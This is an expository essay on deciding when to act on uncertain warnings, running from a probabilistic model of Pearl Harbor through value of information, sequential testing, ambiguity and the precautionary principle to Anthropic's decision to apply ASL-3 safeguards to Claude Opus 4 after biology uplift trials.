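### A model of Pearl Harbor

Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2016) models the weeks before Pearl Harbor using probabilities, costs and lead times. A hypothetical analyst in the navy's War Plans Division starts work on 27 November 1941. Every half-day she updates her estimate of where the Japanese carriers are and where they are going, then decides whether to alert her superiors or wait.

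The analyst begins with Japanese intentions. The carriers have six possible targets: Oahu (the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies), Manila Bay, Thailand, Borneo, the Kuriles and the area around Singapore. They may have orders to go straight to the target or may have time for other tasks first. An army report of July 1941 had listed the other five places but not Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because other reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", which in one of them clearly meant an attack on the American fleet. After negotiations break down and Japanese task forces are reported to be assembling, the analyst gives Manila Bay a probability of 85.5% and Oahu 9.5%.

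Blum and Paté-Cornell model the fleet's position on a map of the Pacific divided into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance the carriers could cover in a day at 27 knots. They give a 100% probability to the fleet starting at Sasebo in Japan, because naval and army intelligence interpreted the 26 November report from the Philippines that way. The fleet had in fact just left the Kuriles. In each half-day, it has a 5% chance of staying in its triangle if its orders are urgent and a 40% chance if they are not. If it moves, it probably moves closer to its target. It attacks when it comes within 300 miles of the target, and it needs at least four and a half days to get that close to Oahu.

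The analyst's only new evidence is radio silence. American stations picked up nothing that they attributed to the carriers after 26 November. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that, if at least one station is working, the probability of hearing nothing in a given half-day is

- 0.8 if the fleet is in home waters or on the open ocean away from any target
- 0.5 if it is near one of the targets
- 0.2 if it is near China or the central Pacific islands that Japan governed, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic.

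They also allow for the chance that the stations themselves are not working, in which case silence means nothing.

Each silent half-day is therefore 1.6 times as probable if the fleet is on the open ocean as if it is near the Philippines. As the silence continues, an immediate attack on Manila looks less likely, and the analyst gives more weight to a delayed attack on Manila and an immediate one on Oahu. But silence is equally probable in home waters and on the open ocean, so she cannot tell from silence alone whether the carriers are in port or halfway to Hawaii. On these figures, the Office of Naval Intelligence made a mistake in treating it as established that they were in port.

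The model probably overstates how much she learns from a long silence. If the fleet has orders not to transmit, it will be silent in every half-day, so ten days of silence are not twenty separate pieces of evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell allow for faulty stations as a shared cause of the silences, but not for Japanese orders.

The last part of the model sets lead times and costs. A response at Oahu or Manila needs two days' notice, while one around Singapore or Borneo needs a week. An attack on Oahu without timely warning costs 1, and an alert for Oahu costs 0.00001. The analyst also discounts future costs by 1.5% a day, because the American chiefs wanted to delay war until more troops and aircraft had reached the Philippines. This gives her a reason not to raise the alarm too early.

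With these figures, she issues an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, although she still thinks an attack there is very unlikely. The probability that day is too small to show up on the paper's graph. On 5 December she puts the chance of an attack within four days at 0.5%, and by 6 December the chance of one within seven days is only 2.5%. Manila Bay is a much more likely target throughout, but a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor would be far more damaging.

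The case for an early alert rests mainly on the assumption that an attack is 100,000 times as bad as a day on alert. If a timely alert prevents the whole loss, the threshold for acting is a one in 100,000 probability of attack. A navy with these preferences would be willing to stay on alert for more than 270 years to prevent one attack. The seven-day probability on 6 December is 2,500 times the threshold, so it would remain far above the threshold even with large errors about the fleet's movements or the meaning of radio silence. Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the records of the White House, the State Department and the armed forces for how much harm the chiefs thought an alert or an attack would do, but found no figures. They say their own figures are supported only by their sense of history, and they present the exercise as an illustration.

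The model also favours an alert by assuming that the carriers are certain to attack one of the targets eventually. Blum and Paté-Cornell write that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature!" This removes the main reason for holding back in the earlier examples, where five in six responses met no threat. The analyst has to weigh only the burden of being early, which at 1.5% a day is a tiny fraction of an already tiny burden. The assumption is fairly reasonable for December 1941, when most officials expected war with Japan, but it would not suit Israel in December 1972 or a monitoring system that sounds mostly for harmless faults.

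The simple threshold shows roughly how a higher alert cost would change the decision. If an alert cost a thousandth of the loss, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the four-day figure of 0.5% on 5 December would still justify an alert with about two days to spare. If an alert cost more than a two-hundredth of the loss, that figure would be too low. If it cost more than a fortieth, even the seven-day figure on 6 December would be too low, and by then there was too little time for the planned response anyway. Blum and Paté-Cornell report that, around the values they chose, their result depended more on the cost of an attack than on the cost of an alert. But that finding applies only to modest changes in those values, and nobody knows whether the true cost of an alert was within a factor of a hundred of their figure.

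Sending the fleet to sea would have interrupted training, which the commanders in Hawaii considered a real drawback. The model also includes the burden of the alert only once, as a fixed amount. Commanders who acted on 2 December would have had to keep the ships at sea or the crews on alert for five more days without any sign of an enemy, and decide each morning whether to continue.

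## Acting now or waiting for the rest

A commander who decides each morning whether to stay on alert may be able to wait for better evidence. The action threshold does not account for this option. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing further evidence, before subtracting any losses from waiting.

Suppose an official puts the probability of a threat at 30%. The harm would be 100, and protection that costs 10 would prevent all of it. Protection is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%, so if he has to choose now, he should protect. If he could get the missing part of the warning at once, and it would settle whether the threat is real, he would pay for protection only if it was. His expected cost would fall from 10 to 3, so the missing part is worth 7 to him.

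### Good's theorem

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option. (Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and losses count as negative.) According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A horse has one chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. The puzzle is why anyone should prefer to bet on the second figure if both are correct for the evidence behind them. Good's answer was that choices made on more evidence turn out at least as well on average.

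1. Let A be the option with the highest expected utility on today's evidence. Its expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities after each possible new result, weighted by how likely each result is.
2. Whatever the result, the person can still choose A. He will switch only if another option then looks better, so his choice after seeing the result is at least as good as A.
3. This holds for every result, so it also holds on average. Looking first is therefore at least as good as choosing A now.

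In symbols, where the E's are the possible results and EU is expected utility:

sum over results of P(E) × [highest EU given E] ≥ highest EU today

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, compare the expected value of choosing the best act after seeing the evidence (an average of maximums) with that of choosing the best act now (a maximum of averages). The second can never be larger than the first. The theorem is about expectations, so a misleading report can still lead an official to drop a precaution he needed.

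Others had found versions of the argument earlier. In 1986 Brian Skyrms came across a two-page proof in an archive at Cambridge, written by Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930. Torsell also names Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who in 1931 published a related argument about repeated bets. One of her examples is a card lying face down, which has a 3 in 13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). If its back is marked, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the chance falls to 1 in 5.

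The two sides of the inequality are equal when A remains a best option after every possible result, so evidence that could not change the choice is not worth waiting for. Suppose the official with the 30% estimate is waiting for a report that has a 60% chance of appearing if the threat is real and a 20% chance if it is not. If it appears, his probability rises to 56%, and if it doesn't, his probability falls to 18%. Both are above 10%, so he will protect in either case and should do it now. Evidence would change his mind only if it were less than about 0.26 times as probable with a real threat as without one. Likewise, an official who thought in 1941 that the first thirteen parts already justified an alert had no reason to wait for Marshall to read all fourteen, since no likely ending would have made him cancel the alert.

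### The risk that the harm comes first

Evidence that is free in money usually takes time. Let q be the probability that, if the threat is real, the harm comes before the missing part does. The official who waits then faces two ways of losing something. With probability 0.3 × q he suffers the full loss of 100, and with probability 0.3 × (1 − q) he learns of the threat in time and pays 10 for protection. His expected cost is

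30q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 27q

Acting now costs 10, so waiting is better only while q is below 7/27 (about 26%). If a real threat has a 5% chance of striking each hour, he can wait five hours for the missing part but not six. He also has to include in q the cases where the missing part arrives before the harm but too late for protection to work.

The limit on q is the odds at the action threshold divided by the current odds, here 1/9 divided by 3/7, so it shrinks as the threat becomes more likely. At a probability of 50%, the official can tolerate an 11% risk that the harm comes first, and at 90% only about 1%. At 10%, where he is indifferent between protecting and doing nothing, he loses nothing by waiting. An official who demands more confirmation because the first reports look serious is therefore making a mistake, unless he also has more time.

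### When evidence can do harm

Good's proof assumes that looking changes only the person's beliefs. This assumption can fail when there is an adversary. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) notes that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first mover's choice hurts the second mover.

In a simple model of a dispute, two states can each stand firm or back down. If both stand firm they fight, and each loses 10. If only one stands firm, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. If both back down, each gains 1. When neither can see the other's choice, they are in equilibrium if each stands firm one time in six, and each then expects to gain about 0.8. But if one state can see the other's choice before making its own, and the other knows this, the other will stand firm because the observer would rather back down than fight. The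 observer then gets nothing. If the observer could look in secret, the other state would behave as before and the observer would expect to gain 2.5. So the observer does worse because its opponent knows it can look. Similarly, a government that openly waits for proof gives an attacker a reason to hide the proof until it is too late to use.

The theorem can also fail for someone who holds an imprecise probability, a range instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele imagine two urns holding ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

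Before betting, the player may learn which urn the coin picked. This tells him nothing useful about the colour, but his probability of black now ranges from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold any number of black marbles from zero to ten. The expected value of the bet therefore ranges from −1 to 3. A player who judges each option by its worst expected value will refuse the bet and get nothing. If he foresees this, he will pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

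Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but they blame the cautious rule more than the imprecise probabilities. They prefer a rule that permits any option not clearly worse than another. Under that rule, the player may pay to avoid the evidence but never has to.

Other exceptions are more mundane. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel, which would spoil the book. An engineer who probes a computer network for an intruder may alert the intruder. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an essay on the proof's assumptions, calls the unrestricted claim "clearly false". One can usually rescue the theorem by treating the damage as a drawback of looking, but then the evidence was never free. An official still has to check what his inquiry will do besides inform him.

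### Rules for when to stop collecting

Officials usually receive evidence in a series of reports rather than one conclusive document, and after each report they have to decide whether to act or wait for another. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for such decisions during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to test munitions without using up too many of them. He published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

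1. Choose the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and of a miss, β.
2. Start with a running likelihood ratio of 1.
3. After each observation, multiply the running ratio by the likelihood ratio of that observation.
4. If the result is at least 1/α, stop and treat the threat as real. If it is at most β, stop and treat it as absent. Otherwise, take another observation.

In the earlier example, a dangerous system fails each safety test half the time and a safe one fails a tenth of the time. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 1%, the stopping limits are 20 and 0.01. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.56. If the system fails the first two tests, the ratio reaches 25, and the engineers stop and declare the system dangerous. If it passes the first eight, the ratio falls to 0.009, and they declare it safe. After the three passes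 in the earlier report, the ratio is 0.17, which is between the limits, so they should go on testing.

On average the procedure takes about 7 tests if the system is dangerous and 12 if it is safe. Engineers who fixed the number of tests in advance would need 19 to reach the same two error rates. The saving isn't guaranteed, because about 15% of safe systems would take more than 19 tests. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe limits of this kind as safe but imprecise. In the example, the actual error rates are about 3% and 0.8%, lower than the engineers asked for. They also recount Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's 1948 proof that, if the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whether or not the threat is real.

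Wald's rule assumes that reports are independent and that there is no deadline, but reports about a possible attack are rarely independent. In 2008 Peter Frazier and Angela Yu showed that when a deadline may cut off the evidence, the best limits for deciding move closer together as time passes, so someone who would have required odds of 20 to 1 on Monday may have to accept much lower odds on Friday.

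Wald's test also assumes that the threat is either present from the start or never present. But a monitoring system must detect a fault or intrusion that may begin at any time, a problem statisticians call quickest change detection. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes the aim as detecting a change as soon as possible after it happens while holding false alarms to a set level.

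The best-known method, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954. The system keeps a running score, adding points for suspicious observations and subtracting them for reassuring ones. The score never goes below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would push it so low that a new fault would take longer to set off the alarm.

Suppose a daily check fails on 10% of days when all is well and on 50% of days after a fault. Each failure adds 3 points to a running score and each pass subtracts 1, roughly in line with the likelihood ratios. If the alarm sounds at 6 points, it catches a fault after about 5 days on average when the score starts at zero, and it gives a false alarm about every 92 days. Raising the limit to 9 points increases the average delay to about 8.5 days and the time between false alarms to about 515 days. Whether the higher limit is better depends on how much damage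 a fault can do in the extra three and a half days.

Like this example, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, measures false alarms by the average time until one occurs. The probability of a false alarm has no clear meaning if nobody can say when the change is likely to come. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, as Gary Lorden defined it, among all rules with the same average time to a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes Albert Shiryaev's alternative for cases where a prior probability for the timing is available. His rule sounds the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a limit. Neither rule can do much to shorten the delay when the evidence is weak. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection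 methods* (2015) explains that a faint change takes much longer to detect than a stark one.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Waiting is worth more when a step is irreversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land that might later turn out to be more valuable untouched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam would bring a gain of 60 if the valley behind it is ordinary and a loss of 100 if the valley is irreplaceable, and that there is a 30% chance it is irreplaceable. The expected gain from building now is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12, so building now is better than never building. But if a survey next year will show which kind of valley it is, the government can wait and build only if the valley is ordinary, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 60 = 42, minus any loss from the year's delay. The government should wait unless that loss is more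 than 30. Economists call this advantage of waiting an option value. It would disappear if the government could later remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, because then it could build first and learn afterwards.

Like the dam, a pre-emptive attack cannot be undone, and neither can destroying a suspect stock of medicine or publishing a secret source's report. Calling up reservists is easier to reverse because the army can send them home, though the lost working days cannot be recovered. So a warning that is too weak to justify an attack may be strong enough to justify a call-up, even if the two would protect the country equally well.

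Inaction can be irreversible too. Once the lead time for a response has passed, the official has lost that option for good, just as the government loses the valley. In the waiting example, q is the probability that this happens before he learns the truth. For this reason, economists have used option value to argue both for delaying climate policy and for acting early. Money spent on a power station that proves unnecessary is hard to recover, which favours delay, but carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere is also hard to recover, which favours early cuts. A general appeal to caution or to keeping options open settles neither case. The decision depends on which options each choice closes, how soon, and how much they would be worth if the news were bad.

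The value of further delay also tends to fall as evidence builds up. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, model a choice between a known reward and one whose value the decision-maker learns only through noisy observations. Delay is often the best policy when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting costs little. But after j observations with a typical error of σ, one more can improve the expected reward by at most

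σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

With a typical error of 10, the second observation is worth at most 2.8 and the ninth at most 0.47. If each one brings a loss of 0.5 through delay and carrying out the choice brings no loss, the decision-maker knows before he starts that no observation after the eighth can be worth the wait. The formula assumes that every observation is equally good and independent of the others, so it does not apply to someone waiting for one decisive document.

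### How people wait

People often wait for information that shouldn't matter to them. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and were offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Among students told that they had passed, 54% chose to buy and 30% chose to pay to wait, and the figures were almost the same for those told that they had failed, at 57% and 31%. But among those told that they would get the result in two days, only 32% chose to buy and 61% chose to pay the $5. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect, and suggested that people want a definite reason for what they do. Students who have passed can treat the holiday as a reward and those who have failed can treat it as a consolation, but students who don't know their result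 have neither reason.

Percentages for separate groups do not prove that any one person was inconsistent. Some students might have wanted the holiday only if they had passed and others only if they had failed, and both would have had good reason to wait. Ignazio Ziano, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with 890 participants, some of whom answered every version. They found the holiday result both in this group and among participants who answered only one version. The effect size was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 in the original study.

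A second problem from the 1992 paper has replicated less well. Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that they had already played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, then offered it to them again. About 69% accepted if they had won the first round and 59% if they had lost, but only 36% if they didn't know. Anton Kühberger and his colleagues did not find this drop in 2001. In the 2021 replication the effect was 0.11, compared with 0.26 originally, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is therefore stronger evidence that people will pay to postpone a decision than that uncertainty makes them turn down a gamble they would otherwise take.

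Waiting can also change the decision that follows. In 1998 Anthony Bastardi and Shafir asked people to judge a mortgage application from a graduate with a good job and an unpaid debt. Of those told at the start that the debt was $5,000, 71% rejected him. Others were told that it was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could wait to find out. After learning that it was $5,000, only 21% rejected him. Both groups ended with the same facts, but those who had waited for the figure seem to have treated it as the deciding factor, and $5,000 was good news compared with $25,000.

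Professionals do this as well. In 2001 Donald Redelmeier, Shafir and Prince Aujla asked dialysis nurses whether they would donate a kidney to a relative. Of those told at the start that they were a suitable match, 44% said yes, compared with 65% of those who first had to decide whether to take the test and then learned they were suitable. Urologists and hospital physicians showed similar differences in their decisions about patients.

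These choices were hypothetical, and none involved a threat that might strike during the wait. But an official who has delayed a response to wait for a missing page could easily give that page too much weight when it arrives. He can guard against this by writing down beforehand what he would do for each thing the page might contain. If the action is the same in every case, he doesn't need to wait for the page.

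### Judging a delay after the cause is known

*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026), a simulation study, shows how the choice of standard can make nearly all waiting look like a mistake. It uses a model of a chemical plant that engineers have long treated as a standard test case. The readings from one group of sensors stop changing because either the network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen. The two faults look identical to the operator. Repairing the link takes 40 minutes, and replacing the module takes an hour. If the operator picks the wrong repair, the plant keeps running on old readings and may drift into an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the fault correctly 97% of the time.

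The full dataset covers 1,990 simulated faults and disturbances and 9,908 decision points. At each decision point, Mohammadi Ruzbahani saved the state of the plant, tried every available action from that state, and recorded the total penalty over the next three hours. A shutdown added 100 penalty points, a repair 2, and a trace 0.2. He then gave each action two scores. The hindsight score was the penalty in the simulation with the true cause. For the belief score, he also ran each action in a second simulation that looked the same to the operator but had the other cause, then averaged the two penalties, weighted by the probability of each cause given the operator's evidence.

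A simplified case shows why the scores differ. Suppose the two causes are equally likely and a wrong repair always ends in a shutdown. An operator who doesn't know the cause has an expected cost of 2 + 0.5 × 100 = 52 by guessing and 2.2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5.2 by tracing first. In hindsight, tracing looks like a waste because the right repair alone costs 2, while tracing first costs at least 2.2.

The table shows how often some form of investigation was the best action when the fault was one of the two lookalikes. The "stress" cases contained more faults for which the right choice mattered, and about half of those cases had no backup channel for the readings.

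| Set of decisions | Best by hindsight score | Best by belief score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix of faults | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| Stress cases with a backup channel | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Stress cases without a backup channel | 1.8% | 33.1% |

An inquiry that asks which action would have worked best, given what everyone now knows, uses the hindsight score and will almost always conclude that the investigation was a delay. Hindsight bias makes this worse, but an unbiased reviewer would have the same problem, because the score leaves out the other possibility that might have been true. Even by the belief score, investigating was the best choice in only a minority of decisions. The best choice was often to repair something at once or to keep watching.

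Mohammadi Ruzbahani also trained the same machine-learning method on each set of scores and measured its regret, or how much worse its choices were than the best available ones. In new stress cases, training on belief scores reduced regret by 11%, and by 27% for the lookalike faults without a backup channel. It made no clear difference in the ordinary mix or where there was a backup, probably because the operator could limit the damage from a wrong first step by switching channels. Training on scores that treated the more strongly indicated cause as certain did worse than training on hindsight scores.

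The faults and costs were all simulated, and no adversary forged or hid evidence. The belief scores covered only one pair of causes and used probabilities taken from the simulator's settings. Few real organisations could calculate probabilities so exactly. The finding about hindsight depends less on those details, since it follows from scoring each action as if the cause had been known. The trained rule investigated more often than the belief scores justified. In 75 stress cases where acting at once was better by at least 10 points, it still gathered evidence first 47% of the time.

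## When no probability can be given: red-team reports and "cannot rule out"

Mohammadi Ruzbahani could take his probabilities from a simulator. A company about to release an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon has nothing comparable. It has no long record of attempts to count, and experts disagree about which parts of the work are hardest. It may have little except a report from a red team, people who deliberately tested the system for dangerous behaviour or weaknesses, and even that may cover an earlier version. If the evidence fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 40%, the company cannot use the action threshold to decide what to do. It can then use an imprecise probability, here the range from 2% to 40%.

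### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the second. A player chooses an urn and a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if it matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn for either colour.

No single probability explains both preferences. Someone who avoids betting on either red or black in the second urn seems to think each has a chance below 50%, but the two chances must add up to 100%. A range explains both preferences, because the chance of each colour in that urn could be anything from 0 to 100%, and a cautious player judges each bet by the low end.

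Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the word for situations in which decision-makers can list the possible states of the world but cannot credibly put probabilities on them. Evidence is ambiguous in a different sense when it fits both a threatening and a harmless explanation, because a reader may still know exactly how probable the evidence is under each.

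In the same year, Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn. He then has an even chance of winning whatever the mix, so he has no reason to avoid that urn. The reply is convincing for urns because the two bets pay the same prize and exactly one of them wins. But a missed threat usually does far more damage than an unnecessary precaution, so an official cannot remove his uncertainty by tossing a coin to decide whether to act.

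### How missing results produce a range

A range need not be a guess. Suppose a red team planned 100 tests and reports on 80, of which the model failed 8. If it passed all 20 of the missing tests, it failed 8% of the total, and if it failed them all, it failed 28%. In general,

overall failure rate = (reported share × reported rate) + (missing share × missing rate)

and the last term can be anything from zero to the whole missing share. A reader who assumes that the results went missing at random gets a single figure, 10%. Manski thinks people make this assumption far more often than they can justify it. He proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger.

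Larger samples do not narrow this kind of range. If a fifth of the results always go missing, the range is 20 points wide whether there are 100 tests or 10,000. Economists call this an identification problem, and only a different kind of evidence can solve it. A red team that tests an early version of a model has the same problem. More tests on that version give a more precise estimate of its failure rate, but they cannot show how much the model changed afterwards.

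### Three rules and one table

Suppose a company doesn't know whether its new model is dangerous and has three options. The losses below are invented. The last column gives each option's greatest regret, which is the most it could lose beyond what the best option would have lost in the same circumstances.

| Option | Loss if the model is harmless | Loss if it is dangerous | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
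| Ordinary release | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Postpone the release | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The company could choose a prior probability of danger and compare expected losses. If it chooses 5%, the expected loss is 5 for an ordinary release, 11.5 for a release with safeguards and 30 for postponing, so it should choose the ordinary release.

Under a rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, someone with a set of priors instead of one should choose the option whose worst expected result is best. If the company can say nothing about the probability, its range runs from 0 to 100%. The worst expected losses are then 100, 40 and 30, so it should postpone.

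A company that minimises its greatest regret needs no probabilities and should release the model with safeguards. Each rule therefore leads to a different option from the same table.

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, narrowing the range can change the decision. If tests narrow it to between 5% and 50%, the worst expected losses become 50 for releasing the model normally, 25 for adding safeguards and 30 for postponing, so the company should add safeguards. With these losses, the company should act as if the top of its range were the true probability. It should release normally if the top is below about 14%, add safeguards if it is between 14% and 67%, and postpone if it is higher. The bottom of the range makes no difference, so the company needs to know which high probabilities its tests can rule out.

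All three rules have weaknesses. Averaging needs a prior probability that the evidence does not supply, and a prior of 20% would have favoured safeguards. Its defenders reply that every choice implies a probability, so people might as well state one. Choosing safeguards here, for example, means acting as if the danger were between 14% and 67% likely.

A worst-case rule can let a far-fetched possibility determine the decision. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of how economists turn studies into policy advice, reports the common complaint that the worst cases in such calculations are often implausible. It suggests recalculating the worst case from the possibilities that remain after the data arrive, but *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows that this can create an inconsistency. Suppose a policy has an effect between 1 and 3 if it works and between −3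 and −1 if it backfires. The two outcomes are equally likely, and an official is sure that the average effect is zero. Approving the policy then has an expected value of zero under every prior he allows. Now suppose a perfectly reliable study will show whether the policy works. The worst remaining effect will be 1 if it works and −3 if it backfires, for an average of −1. The official can therefore foresee that his worst-case value for approval will fall from zero to −1 on average. If he held a single probability, conservation of expected evidence would forbid this. Lim's benchmark is to choose the whole plan before seeing the data. For a developer, this would mean deciding before the tests what it will do after each result.

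The regret rule has a different flaw, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding a reckless option can change which of the other options the rule recommends. Suppose the company could also publish the model for anyone to download, which would gain 65 if the model is harmless and lose 1,000 if it is dangerous. Nobody would choose this, but it raises the greatest regret of the safeguards option to 75, because a company that added safeguards to a harmless model would have missed the gain of 65. The greatest regret of an ordinary release stays at 70, so the rule now recommends an ordinary release.

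Manski still favours minimising regret, partly because it leads decision-makers to spread their risks. Suppose between 40% and 60% of patients recover with treatment A, and between 30% and 90% with treatment B. Under the worst-case rule, doctors would give everyone A. The greatest regret is 50 points for A and 30 for B, so under the regret rule they would give everyone B if all patients must have the same treatment. If they can divide the patients, they would give B to 62.5% and A to the rest, which cuts the greatest regret to about 19 points. An AI developer that opens access in stages spreads its risk in a similar way, but the gain is smaller if one malicious user in the first group could do all the damage.

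### Inductive risk

Concluding that a system is safe requires deciding how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot make such judgments from the evidence alone. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and that judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison needs much stronger support than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

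A larger possible loss lowers the action threshold, the probability at which a response is worthwhile. A red-team finding may therefore be strong enough to justify safeguards but far too weak to publish as an established fact.

In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make during their research, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer in animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance reduces false positives, which lead to too much regulation, but increases false negatives, which lead to too little. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov make a related complaint about medical trials, which by convention allow a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference and a 10–20% chance of missing a real one. No theory justifies these figures for someone who cares about patients. In a study of a possible danger, the convention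 allows a higher rate of misses than of false alarms, when the opposite may be better.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a claim about what the probability is. Manski also thinks nobody has to accept one hypothesis and reject its rivals, but he would have scientists report a range. This is a better division of labour, because the person who will bear the losses can weigh them. Some inductive risk remains, because somebody still has to judge which possibilities are credible enough to include, and a red team still has to decide how long to keep trying before it reports that a model cannot do something.

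### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle applies a similar idea to law. Its mildest well-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. The declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, goes further. It calls for precautions even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

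The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions carry risks of their own. A ban on the insecticide DDT may protect wildlife but let malaria spread. Slow approval of medicines spares some patients side effects but denies others a cure. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks, often the vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the rest.

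Some defenders point out that the objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, which only rules out one excuse for delay. Sunstein accepts this but thinks the mild version is too obvious to settle difficult questions. Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that worst-case reasoning should apply only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could realistically face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), added a consistency test: a precaution is not justified if the version of the principle used to support it would also forbid it. A DDT ban fails this test if the evidence that the ban spreads malaria is as good as the evidence that DDT does serious harm.

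Sunstein's objection succeeds against any rule based only on the "dangerous" column of a table like the one above, but not against a rule that also takes into account the losses in the "harmless" column. Sunstein also allows for special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how large a sure loss is worth accepting to avoid such a catastrophe.

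### Claude Opus 4 and the biology tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had written a rule of this type into its policy on model safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic explained that a model needs stronger safeguards if it has reached a stated threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stronger safeguards were AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one level above those on earlier models.

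Anthropic had partly made the decision before the tests. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company resolved after its previous release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to apply stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

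The main test was a small controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, gives average scores of 25% for the first group and 63% for the users of Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. The company had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible, because each average had a margin of 13 points. If the first group had scored 22%, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

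Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83% on one long virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 72% on another, which was in the uncertain range. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold for concern of 27. Red-teamers from Deloitte, a consulting firm, found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every plan in the trial also contained a critical failure.

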